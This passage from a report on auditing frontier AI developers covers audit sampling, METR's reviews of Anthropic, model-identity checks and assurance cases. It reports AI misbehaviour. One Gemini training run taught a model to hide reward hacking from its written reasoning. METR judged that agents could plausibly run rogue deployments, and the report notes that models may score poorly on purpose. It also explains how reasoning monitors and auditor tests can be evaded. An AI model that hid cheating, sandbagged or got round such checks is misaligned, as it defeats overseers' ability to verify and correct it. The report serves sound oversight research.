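Suppose managers failed to approve a fraction *p* of the changes. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains no unapproved change is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for rare failures in a model. If *p* is 5%, then

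0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If at least 5% of the changes lacked approval, the chance that all 59 changes in a sample were approved would be less than 5%. An auditor who finds that all 59 were approved can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of all the changes lacked approval. If one sampled change lacked approval, the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no others to reach the same conclusion.

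Even if every change in the sample was approved, several hundred of the 10,000 could still be unapproved, since five per cent of 10,000 is 500. A bank may be able to accept that if the changes are small and similar and other controls would catch the worst ones.

The method doesn't work for a developer with a dozen major releases a year, most obviously because there aren't 59 cases to sample. A smaller sample could miss a skipped review. If the developer skipped the committee's review for one of 12 releases and the auditor picked four at random, the auditor would have a one in three chance of picking that release. Even a sample of 11 would miss it one time in 12. The auditor therefore has to examine all 12, which is feasible because there are so few.

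Once the auditor has checked all 12 releases from 2026, the conclusion about that year has no sampling error. A forecast would be much less certain. If each release had the same independent chance of a skipped review, 12 releases with no skipped review would show with 95% confidence only that this chance was below about 22%. Someone who wants to know whether the company will follow the rule next year learns more from the design of the controls than from the 2026 record.

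Sampling also treats every case as equally important. Eleven of the releases might be small improvements, while the twelfth is the first model that can give real help with a biological weapon. A company that reviewed the eleven and skipped the twelfth would have followed its rule 92% of the time but missed the one review that mattered. Skipped reviews are also unlikely to be random, because people are most tempted to skip one when a competitor has just launched something and the new model is much better than the last. The auditor should therefore look hardest at the releases the company rushed most.

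A random sample is still useful for frequent, routine steps that support the release decision. An auditor could sample the thousands of graded answers behind a hazard-test score, or staff requests for access to an unreleased model. Homewood and colleagues describe a reviewer who tests a random set of controls for each objective. That would save time on the minor controls, but the reviewer should always include the block on unapproved releases.

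### Rating and reporting deviations

Suppose the auditor examines all 12 releases and finds two deviations. In May, the committee approved a model two days after its launch. In September, it approved a model in time, but engineers then loosened one of the model's filters before release.

The auditor rates each deviation by what could have happened, not only by the harm that followed, and asks whether another control would have caught it and whether the same cause could affect other releases. The test results for the May model may have been excellent, but the release software let the model through before anyone on the committee had seen them, and it would have let a dangerous model through too.

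American financial auditors grade problems with a company's controls on a scale that would suit this case. From mildest to worst, the grades are deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness. A material weakness means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls won't prevent or catch a serious error in time. The late approval in May looks like the equivalent of a material weakness unless something else would have stopped a dangerous release. The September change could be minor or serious, depending on what the filter blocked, and the auditor might need to test the model to find out.

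The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is published. Brundage and colleagues recommend this but add that the company must not gain undue influence over the conclusions. The final report should list the controls the auditor tested, the period covered, the evidence, each deviation and the company's planned response to it. It should also identify anything the auditor could not determine. If the logs for April are missing, for example, the auditor shouldn't treat April as a month without deviations.

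### Methods written for AI

Raji and colleagues set out one of the first full methods for auditing AI development from the inside. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors establish what the system is for and which of the company's principles apply to it.
2. **Mapping:** they work out who is building the system and whom it could affect.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that the developers should have produced along the way.
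4. **Testing:** they test the system for conflicts with the principles.
5. **Reflection:** they weigh the results and decide what the company should fix, or whether it should launch the system at all.

Each stage has its own documentation requirements, so the audit itself leaves a record. To illustrate the method, Raji and colleagues imagine a large software consultancy that has adopted five principles, including privacy and transparency, and tries SMACTR on two client projects.

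SMACTR combines a process audit with a model audit, and follows one system towards its launch instead of checking a year of releases. In the running example, an auditor using it in May could have asked the company to wait for the committee. But broad principles are harder to test than a rule about who must review what. A fictional example also can't show how many faults the method would find in a real company.

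Homewood and colleagues wrote for outsiders and addressed the narrower question of whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. By May 2025, 12 companies had published such frameworks, and two, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning outside checks of their compliance. Homewood and colleagues call these checks "compliance reviews" because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. They distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company could pass a compliance review by following a very weak framework.

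They discuss six choices in designing a review and suggest three versions, from the cheapest to the most thorough.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public statements | The same, plus internal procedures and staff interviews | All of these, plus observation of daily work and technical evidence |
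| Test of compliance | The framework's own wording | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key outsiders | A summary, with private details for key outsiders |
| Response to a failure | No delay to the company's plans | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until the key areas comply |
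| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would probably miss both deviations in the running example, because board minutes are unlikely to record the hour of a launch or a late change to a filter. The public would learn only that a review had taken place. This version might still be a useful first step for a company that has never let an outsider look at its procedures. The more ambitious version could catch the late approval, since its evidence includes approval emails and interviews. The comprehensive version includes technical evidence, which would make the altered filter easiest to find.

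Even the comprehensive version happens only once a year, so a reviewer might discover a skipped review many months after the model's release. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic assessments of slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after events such as a major release. The extra reviews suit the hazard-test rule better, because reviewers could find a mistake soon after each release, in time for the company to withdraw the model.

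Homewood and colleagues also consider rating the maturity of a company's processes instead of checking controls. Their example is a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous abilities. A company at the lowest of five levels makes few forecasts or none, while one at the third level makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. Maturity ratings work well for activities that people can do more or less skilfully, but are less suitable for strict rules, because a company with a mature release process could still ship one unreviewed model.

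### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A series of reviews by METR provides the best public record of outsiders examining a frontier developer's internal evidence. Anthropic wrote reports arguing that the risk from its models was low, and METR judged whether the evidence supported that conclusion. The reviews were not full process audits, but much of the evidence concerned what Anthropic's staff had done, so the reviewers met many of the difficulties a process auditor would face.

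Anthropic published the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for possible future duties under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

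METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of work. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of a critical review by another Anthropic team, and the internal evidence behind the company's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that it had not trained the model to hide an ability. They asked the company to let its employees see the answers, which would make a false answer riskier.

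One of those answers turned out to be wrong. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, pressure that could make the reasoning misleading. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems to have given its first answer in good faith, but it had not checked the answer thoroughly, and an outsider's follow-up question exposed this.

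METR agreed that the risk was low, but it could not check everything. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also had only Anthropic's word that the company had received no internal reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage.

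The next review, in March 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions more than two dozen questions to Anthropic, and the answers brought out details that the company's report had omitted. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of them, but staff reviewed the failures and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%.

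METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

#### A survey with two faults

A review from May 2026 gives an example of a control with faults in both its design and its operation. Anthropic needed to know whether Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research, which would have required stronger precautions. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

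According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available in Anthropic's employee survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as 16 who each put it at 45%. The survey therefore could not show that the risk was very low, however carefully Anthropic ran it. Employees could also see from the title that the survey was about a specific danger threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

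Anthropic then made a mistake in reporting the results. Five of the 16 participants had at first given more worrying answers. Three had called the change likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but not the other 11. It then reported that no participant believed the model had reached the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The reviewers had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but they had seen only summaries of the conversations.

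METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its own conclusion on its tests and on the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. A process auditor should treat the inadequate evidence as a failed control, even though the model was probably safe, because the same survey could have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model.

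Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either of these reviews but did not use it. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so readers would probably have noticed if one had never appeared.

#### Wider access and more redactions

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined how four companies used AI internally instead of examining a single model. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant to the risk.

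In November, METR published a much deeper investigation than the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes interviews with staff and data on training, computing power use and unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

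Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible. The agreement did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing, but has to trust METR about what the missing evidence contains.

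METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), raises a problem for anyone who audits a safety framework. The reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Many safety frameworks require stronger precautions only after a model crosses a threshold, and the company usually decides whether that has happened. If it wrongly decides that a model is still below the threshold, the stronger precautions don't take effect, and an auditor who checks only whether staff took the precautions in force will find no deviation. The threshold decision is therefore itself a control, and the auditor has to test its design and operation.

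## What each kind of audit can show, and how the two are joined

A model auditor can learn how a model behaves, but usually not whether the company followed its own rules in building it. A process audit can show whether it did, but not whether the model is safe. Anyone who wants to know both how the model behaves and whether the company followed its rules needs both audits, and needs to be sure that they cover the same model.

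### The two audits compared

| | Model audit | Process audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model, or of a product built on it | What staff did over a stated period |
| Criterion | A claim about the model's behaviour or abilities, ideally with a number | A rule, promise or standard for how staff work |
| Evidence | Answers to tests, and sometimes the model's inner workings | Records, interviews, observation and steps the auditor repeats |
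| Skills | Machine learning, statistics and knowledge of the hazard, such as virology | Testing controls, interviewing, and enough engineering to follow a release |
| How long a finding stays valid | Until the model, its settings or its uses change, which may take only days | Until the procedures, the staff or the pressures on them change, often months |
| Typical false assurance | "The model passed, so the company is careful" | "The company followed its procedure, so the model is safe" |

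A correct finding stays true of the version or period that the auditor examined, but it eventually stops being a useful guide to the present.

Few people have all the skills in the table. A virologist who can tell whether an answer would help a terrorist may never have read a release log. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect a lead auditor to bring in subcontractors with different skills and combine their findings about a company's models, computing hardware and governance.

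The false assurances are tempting because there is some truth in both: careful companies probably do produce safer models on average.

### Four combinations

A process is sound if the company designed its controls well and its staff carry them out. Both sound and unsound processes can produce a safe or an unsafe model, so there are four possible combinations.

| Process | Model | What a model auditor would find | What a process auditor would find |
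|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Safe | No problem | No problem |
| Sound | Unsafe | The danger, if the tests reach it | No problem |
| Unsound | Safe | No problem | The weak or skipped step |
| Unsound | Unsafe | The danger, if the tests reach it | The weak or skipped step, but not the danger itself |

A company with a sound process can still release an unsafe model. For example, its testers might use the best methods available in March, and somebody might discover a new way past the filters in June. A process auditor would rightly give the company a good report, but somebody has to attack the model to find the weakness.

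A company with an unsound process can also release a harmless model by luck. Its staff might forget to run the hazard tests on a small translation model that turns out to be harmless. A model auditor would find nothing wrong, and the company might cite this as proof that the tests were unnecessary. The tests were unnecessary for that model, but nobody knew that at the time, and staff could as easily forget them for a more capable model. A process auditor would report the missed tests, giving the company a reason to fix its process before that happens.

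When the process is unsound and the model is unsafe, the two auditors can help each other. A process auditor who learns that the company never tested its chatbot in Welsh can suggest that the model auditor start with Welsh. If the model auditor finds a dangerous answer, the process auditor can be asked to find out which control should have stopped it.

Clean reports from both the process audit and the model audit are the hardest result to interpret, because the company may be careful and its model safe, or both auditors may have missed something.

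Some invented numbers show how much a second audit can add. Out of 100 releases, 80 come from sound processes and 20 from unsound ones. Two of the 80 models are unsafe, and so are four of the 20. Model auditors notice half of the unsafe models, process auditors notice three-quarters of the unsound processes, and neither raises false alarms. On average:

- Model auditors alone would find three of the six unsafe models.
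- Process auditors alone would flag 15 releases, including three of the unsafe models, but they couldn't tell which three.
- Together they would find or flag 4.5 of the six.

The improvement from 3 to 4.5 depends on the auditors making mistakes independently. If both work from the same incomplete list of models, they will miss the same releases, and the second audit will add less.

### A training fault that tests could misread

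A process auditor may also find that the evidence a model auditor prefers is unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, such as writing a program that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. But a model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide its cheating instead of giving it up.

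*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe the Argon that customers use. Over training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

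An auditor who searched the model's reasoning for admissions of hacking could have concluded that the model was improving. If the model began with 1,000 hacks, and hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, its reasoning would have mentioned 888 hacks at the start and about 801 out of 1,260 at the end. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by a tenth, while unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459.

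In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full-scale run.

A model auditor could have caught this fault without training records by checking the solutions, as Google did, but would have needed the records to explain it and to find other models that might have it. A process auditor can ask a developer exactly what text its graders received, and warn the model auditor if that text included the reasoning. Anthropic made a similar mistake with several of its models, so the question is worth asking every developer.

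### Is it the same model?

The warning is useful only if both auditors are looking at the same model. They have to confirm that the model they tested is the one people use, and that the company built it by the process it describes. A company can get this wrong by accident, or a dishonest one could give the auditor a safer model than its customers get.

**Version records** are the simplest way to connect a test to a release. The auditor runs the model's weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file that produces the same string. The auditor records the string during the test and compares it with the released file's string.

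This comparison doesn't cover the software that runs the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely next words, so some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The weights could have been correct throughout. The auditor also has to trust someone's account of which file the servers are running.

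**Statistical signatures** come from the answers customers get. Models differ in their wording, so an auditor can compare a service's answers with those of the model it is supposed to run. Telling models apart is easy if they are very different. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a classifier told different models' texts apart with about 98% accuracy. But the paper's own classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, when distinguishing four models from quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save money.

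An auditor can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. The model may be able to give its family name but not its size, and its provider can instruct it to give another name. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider could recognise an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor therefore needs questions that look like ordinary use.

There is some evidence that unofficial resellers swap models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 model services from three resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in quality doesn't identify the model behind a service, and that even a fingerprint matching another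 model doesn't prove the service runs that model. We can also learn little from their results about how often frontier developers swap models.

#### Detecting a few substituted answers

A provider could make substitution harder to detect by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that needs only the returned text and a copy of the advertised model. The auditor uses the copy to work out how surprising each answer is, given the question:

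*z* = (the answer's surprise − the surprise expected from the model) / standard deviation

An answer is surprising if the model would have been unlikely to choose those words. Scores also vary between honest providers because they use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

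If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one genuine answer in 740 would score that high. Real scores don't follow one closely, so the auditor sets the limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings. A provider fails if it returns more of these high-scoring answers than honest use would normally produce under any of these combinations.

The researchers built test batches from real and locally generated answers. When a substitute answered about 20 of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

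All three poor results involved the previous release of the same model, at the same size. In one, the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. This is a problem for safety auditors because the models most easily confused with the tested one are its close relatives, such as last month's version or a copy without some of its safety training.

Auditors can detect smaller differences if the provider cooperates. A model chooses its tokens (the words and pieces of words it writes) partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the auditor use the same seed, and the auditor checks the provider's answer against a trusted copy of the model. Computers round numbers in slightly different ways, so the match isn't perfect, but more than 98% of the tokens agreed. The method could identify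 a heavily quantized copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

An auditor could use this method every week on a random sample of real answers. But like *API-TAIL*, it requires a copy of the model, which frontier developers rarely give to outsiders. The auditor would probably have to run the check on the company's premises or in a secure enclave.

#### Hardware attestation

Through hardware attestation, an enclave can also sign a statement about what ran inside it, using a key that never leaves the chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to let an auditor test a company's model without the auditor seeing the model or the company seeing the tests. The company loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model and the tests. Customers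 who later use the model in an enclave can check that its hash matches the one in the statement.

This would be stronger evidence than a company's word that the tested model is the one in use, but the prototype was slow and expensive. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. It also ran only a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had to quantize to make it fit. The quantized model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the original scored 58.9%, though other differences in the set-up explain part of the gap. An auditor would have to decide whether tests of the quantized model were good evidence about the original.

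Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal cost. When they wrote, such chips couldn't yet work together inside one enclave, as the largest models require. Users also have to trust the company that makes the hardware. Attestation doesn't affect the quality of the tests, so twenty easy biology questions would still be a poor test inside an enclave.

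### Was it built as described?

An auditor might confirm that the tested model is the one in use and still know nothing about how the company made it. Developers usually log their training runs, but *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) points out that common logging tools typically don't authenticate what they record. An outsider who receives such a log can't be sure that nobody has edited it.

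In the proposed system, each stage from preparing the data to deploying the model leaves a signed log entry with hashes of the stage's inputs and outputs. An auditor might read that training on dataset A produced model B, that staff ran the hazard tests on model B, and that engineers then deployed model C. If no entry explains how B became C, somebody changed the model after the tests or failed to record a step.

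Spoczynski and colleagues tried the system on two small language models during further training. A frontier training run is much larger and may involve several data centres and hundreds of staff, but the method of checking would be much the same.

A signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be wrong. Even a complete history of one model can't rule out a second model with no history. An auditor would have to look for that second model in billing or computing records.

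Logs also contain only what somebody decided to record. A signed log of Google's training run would have helped an auditor find the misplaced penalty if it had included the exact text sent to the grader. If it had recorded only that a penalty for shortcuts was in use, the run would have looked fine.

### Putting the evidence into one argument

By this point an auditor may have test scores, hashes, logs and notes from interviews. An assurance case sets them out so readers can see whether they support the conclusion. One common form is Claims-Arguments-Evidence. A claim is a statement somebody wants to establish. Evidence is something the auditor can point to, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

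The argument that connects evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. For example, "the model got 40% on a virology exam" is evidence, and "the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon" is a claim. Somebody has to explain why a model would need to score more than 40% to help, and that explanation may be poor.

Large claims need several smaller ones to support them. A developer might claim: "No model above our hazard threshold is released without its safeguard." An auditor could divide this claim as follows:

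| Sub-claim | Kind | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company's list includes every model it has released | Process | Billing and server records |
| Staff tested every model on the list before release | Process | Dated test logs |
| The version they tested is the version they released | Link between the two | Hashes, statistical signatures, attestation |
| A model that scores below the threshold lacks the dangerous ability | Model | Expert attempts to bring out the ability, including by further training |
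| Every model that scored above the threshold got a safeguard | Process | Release approvals and settings |
| The safeguard resists people who try to get past it | Model | Attacks by a red team |
| The safeguard is on wherever people can use the model | Process and model | Logs of settings, and test requests sent through every product |

If all seven are true, the company has not released a dangerous model without a working safeguard. Read literally, the company's claim doesn't require the safeguard to resist attack, because even an ineffective filter counts as a safeguard. But most readers will assume the safeguard works, so an auditor who hasn't tested it should say so prominently.

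Dividing the claim also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If the auditor is 95% sure of each sub-claim, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven are true is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

If the doubts are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is lowest if the seven 5% chances of error never overlap, and highest if they always coincide.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a model with a low score lacks the dangerous ability. Someone more skilled or more patient than the testers might get better results from the model. The model might also do badly on purpose, which auditors have found hard to detect. Most of the other sub-claims are about what people did or didn't do, so an auditor can look for records.

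An error here would not show up in the release records, so more process auditing would help very little. If the auditor is 70% sure of this sub-claim and 99% sure of each of the other six, the chance that all seven are true is about 66%, again assuming independence. Complete certainty about the other six would raise that chance only to 70%.

The next weakest part is probably the claim that the company's list is complete. The developer's claim begins with "no model", so one forgotten release can make it false. The sub-claim that the safeguard is on everywhere has a similar problem, as Anthropic found with its contractor platforms.

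Assurance cases have mostly covered a particular product, such as one plane or one power plant. Brundage and colleagues would like researchers to develop an "organizational safety and security case" that covers a whole AI company and combines different kinds of evidence about its risks.

### Governance, model and application

The sub-claims in the table concern one company, but several companies may share responsibility for an AI product. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing language models in three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit examines the model, and an application audit examines a product built with it. In the terms used here, a governance audit is mostly a process audit, and an application audit is a model audit of the finished product.

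Treating applications as a separate layer is useful because the model's developer often doesn't build them. A start-up might build a pharmacy chatbot on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The developer's auditors may have tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but not whether it gives correct drug doses for children. A hospital that wants to use the chatbot therefore needs an audit of the application, even if the developer has a good audit report.

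The application auditor also depends on the other layers. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the chatbot's behaviour may change even though the start-up has done nothing, so the auditor should check that the developer has promised to tell the start-up about such changes. A dangerous answer in one application may come from a fault in the shared model, so the developer and the makers of other applications should hear about it too.

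### Four levels of assurance

How thoroughly an auditor can check an argument like the one about safeguards depends on time and access. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 give a rough idea of what an auditor can achieve with a given amount of effort.

| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and a little private information about the company | Achievable, with early pilots already done |
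| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, and interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and the right to examine any system, process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, and full access for several independent teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

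At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company reports about itself. The auditor can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between the company's policy and its documents, but not a difference between the documents and what staff do. To check the claim about safeguards, the auditor could test one model and its filter but could conclude little about the company's other releases.

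AAL-2 is the lowest level that really combines the model audit with the process audit. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads release checklists and records of decisions, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. Statistical signatures help confirm that the tested models are the ones in use. This evidence could show that staff tested the sampled models before release and that the tested versions match those in use. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so the audit could miss an undisclosed model.

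An auditor would probably need AAL-3 to be confident that the company's list is complete. At that level, the auditor would watch training runs and deployments as they happen and compare them with the company's use of computing power. AAL-4 is for very sceptical readers, who might still worry that the company had tampered with the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

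No level removes the weakest part of the argument about safeguards. Deeper access gives auditors better ways to look for a hidden ability, but Brundage and colleagues expect some doubt to remain even at AAL-3 about unknown weaknesses in the best alignment methods.

Higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

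They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Some later work has features of AAL-2, notably METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic and Apollo Research's four-month pilot inside OpenAI.

Besides long visits and good access, AAL-2 requires the auditor to repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that the tested models are the ones in use, and look at the company's practices more broadly. METR's assessment mainly covered how fast AI research was accelerating, and Apollo has access only within an agreed scope, so neither organization's work is clearly an AAL-2 audit.

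## Turning a policy, standard or law into something an auditor can test

Even an auditor with full access needs a rule specific enough that the company could have broken it. If a company promises "appropriate testing" in its policy, almost any testing will satisfy that promise, and readers will learn very little from a finding that the company complied.

Before an audit starts, the auditor can ask what facts would count as a failure. If a policy says a safety committee must review every model's hazard tests before release, releasing a model before that review is a failure. It is hard to think of facts that would count as a failure under a policy that says only "we release models responsibly". A testable rule usually names who must act, which models it covers, when the step must happen and what record it leaves.

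A company can follow a precise rule without achieving its purpose, though. An auditor could easily check a rule that the committee must spend 30 minutes on each model, but the committee could spend that time talking about something else. Companies also need some room for judgement, because nobody can foresee every danger of a technology that changes every few months. The auditor's job is easier if the policy separates the steps that leave a record from the decisions that depend on judgement.

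### Company policies

A company that writes its own policy also decides how easy it is to comply with. Suppose the hazard-test rule ends with "The committee may approve a release if it judges the remaining risk acceptable." An auditor can confirm that the committee met, saw the results and voted. But the committee would comply even if it approved a model that most outside experts would have blocked, because the policy requires only the committee's own judgement. The company could keep this discretion and make it easier to audit by requiring the committee to write down its reasons, and any dissent, before each release. An auditor could then report a missing explanation, or one that contradicts the test results.

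Undefined thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards for any model that gives beginners "significant help" with planning a biological attack. The company runs a trial on a harmless substitute task, in which 100 beginners use only the internet and another 100 also use the model. Biologists judge that 20 of the first group and 28 of the second produced a workable plan.

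The success rate rose by 8 percentage points, but some of that could be luck. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.28 × 0.72/100) ≈ 0.060,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 20 points. The company could truthfully report that the trial did not show that the model helps at all. A critic could truthfully reply that the trial did not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

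An auditor can settle this only if the framework states how large an effect matters and what happens when the evidence is unclear. Rules that look similar can give opposite results on the same data. "We add safeguards unless we are 95% confident that the increase is below 10 points" would require safeguards here, but "we add safeguards once we are 95% confident that there is an increase" would not.

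Companies should change their policies when they learn something new, but a company about to break a rule can rewrite it instead. The auditor therefore needs a dated copy of every version and has to test each release against the version in force that day. A release could still pass this test because the company loosened the policy the night before, so the report should also list any release that an earlier version would have blocked.

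An auditor might truthfully sign a statement that all 12 of a company's releases in a year followed the policy in force at the time, but that two would have broken the version in force a month earlier. The company may have had good reasons for changing the policy, and readers can ask what they were. A company could also make its policy more credible by promising that any change weakening it will take effect only after, say, 60 days.

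### Standards and certificates

A published standard solves part of this problem, because the company can't rewrite it. The best-known one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023 and sets requirements for the management system an organisation uses to run its AI work. Senior managers have to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff have to assess the risks of their AI systems and the possible effects on people, decide how to deal with those risks, keep records, run internal audits and correct the problems they find. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and reporting concerns, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out.

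ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for a model. The organisation decides how much risk to accept, so two developers could both earn a certificate even if one would release models that the other would block. The organisation also chooses the scope, which might be the whole company or a single product line. A certifier could truthfully sign that a company "runs a management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 for the development of its chatbot". That would not show that the chatbot is safe, and the certifier may have looked at the chatbot's records only as a sample of how the management system works.

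Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with yearly visits from auditors in between. A frontier developer may replace its main model several times in that period without affecting the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. These include what auditors need to know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. This should help, since auditors from other industries may not know how AI models are trained. But a better-qualified certifier still applies the same criterion, and the certificate still covers the management system.

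A certificate can help a hospital choose between two small suppliers, because it suggests that the certified company has someone responsible for complaints and looks for its own mistakes. It is much less useful for finding out whether a particular model can help a terrorist.

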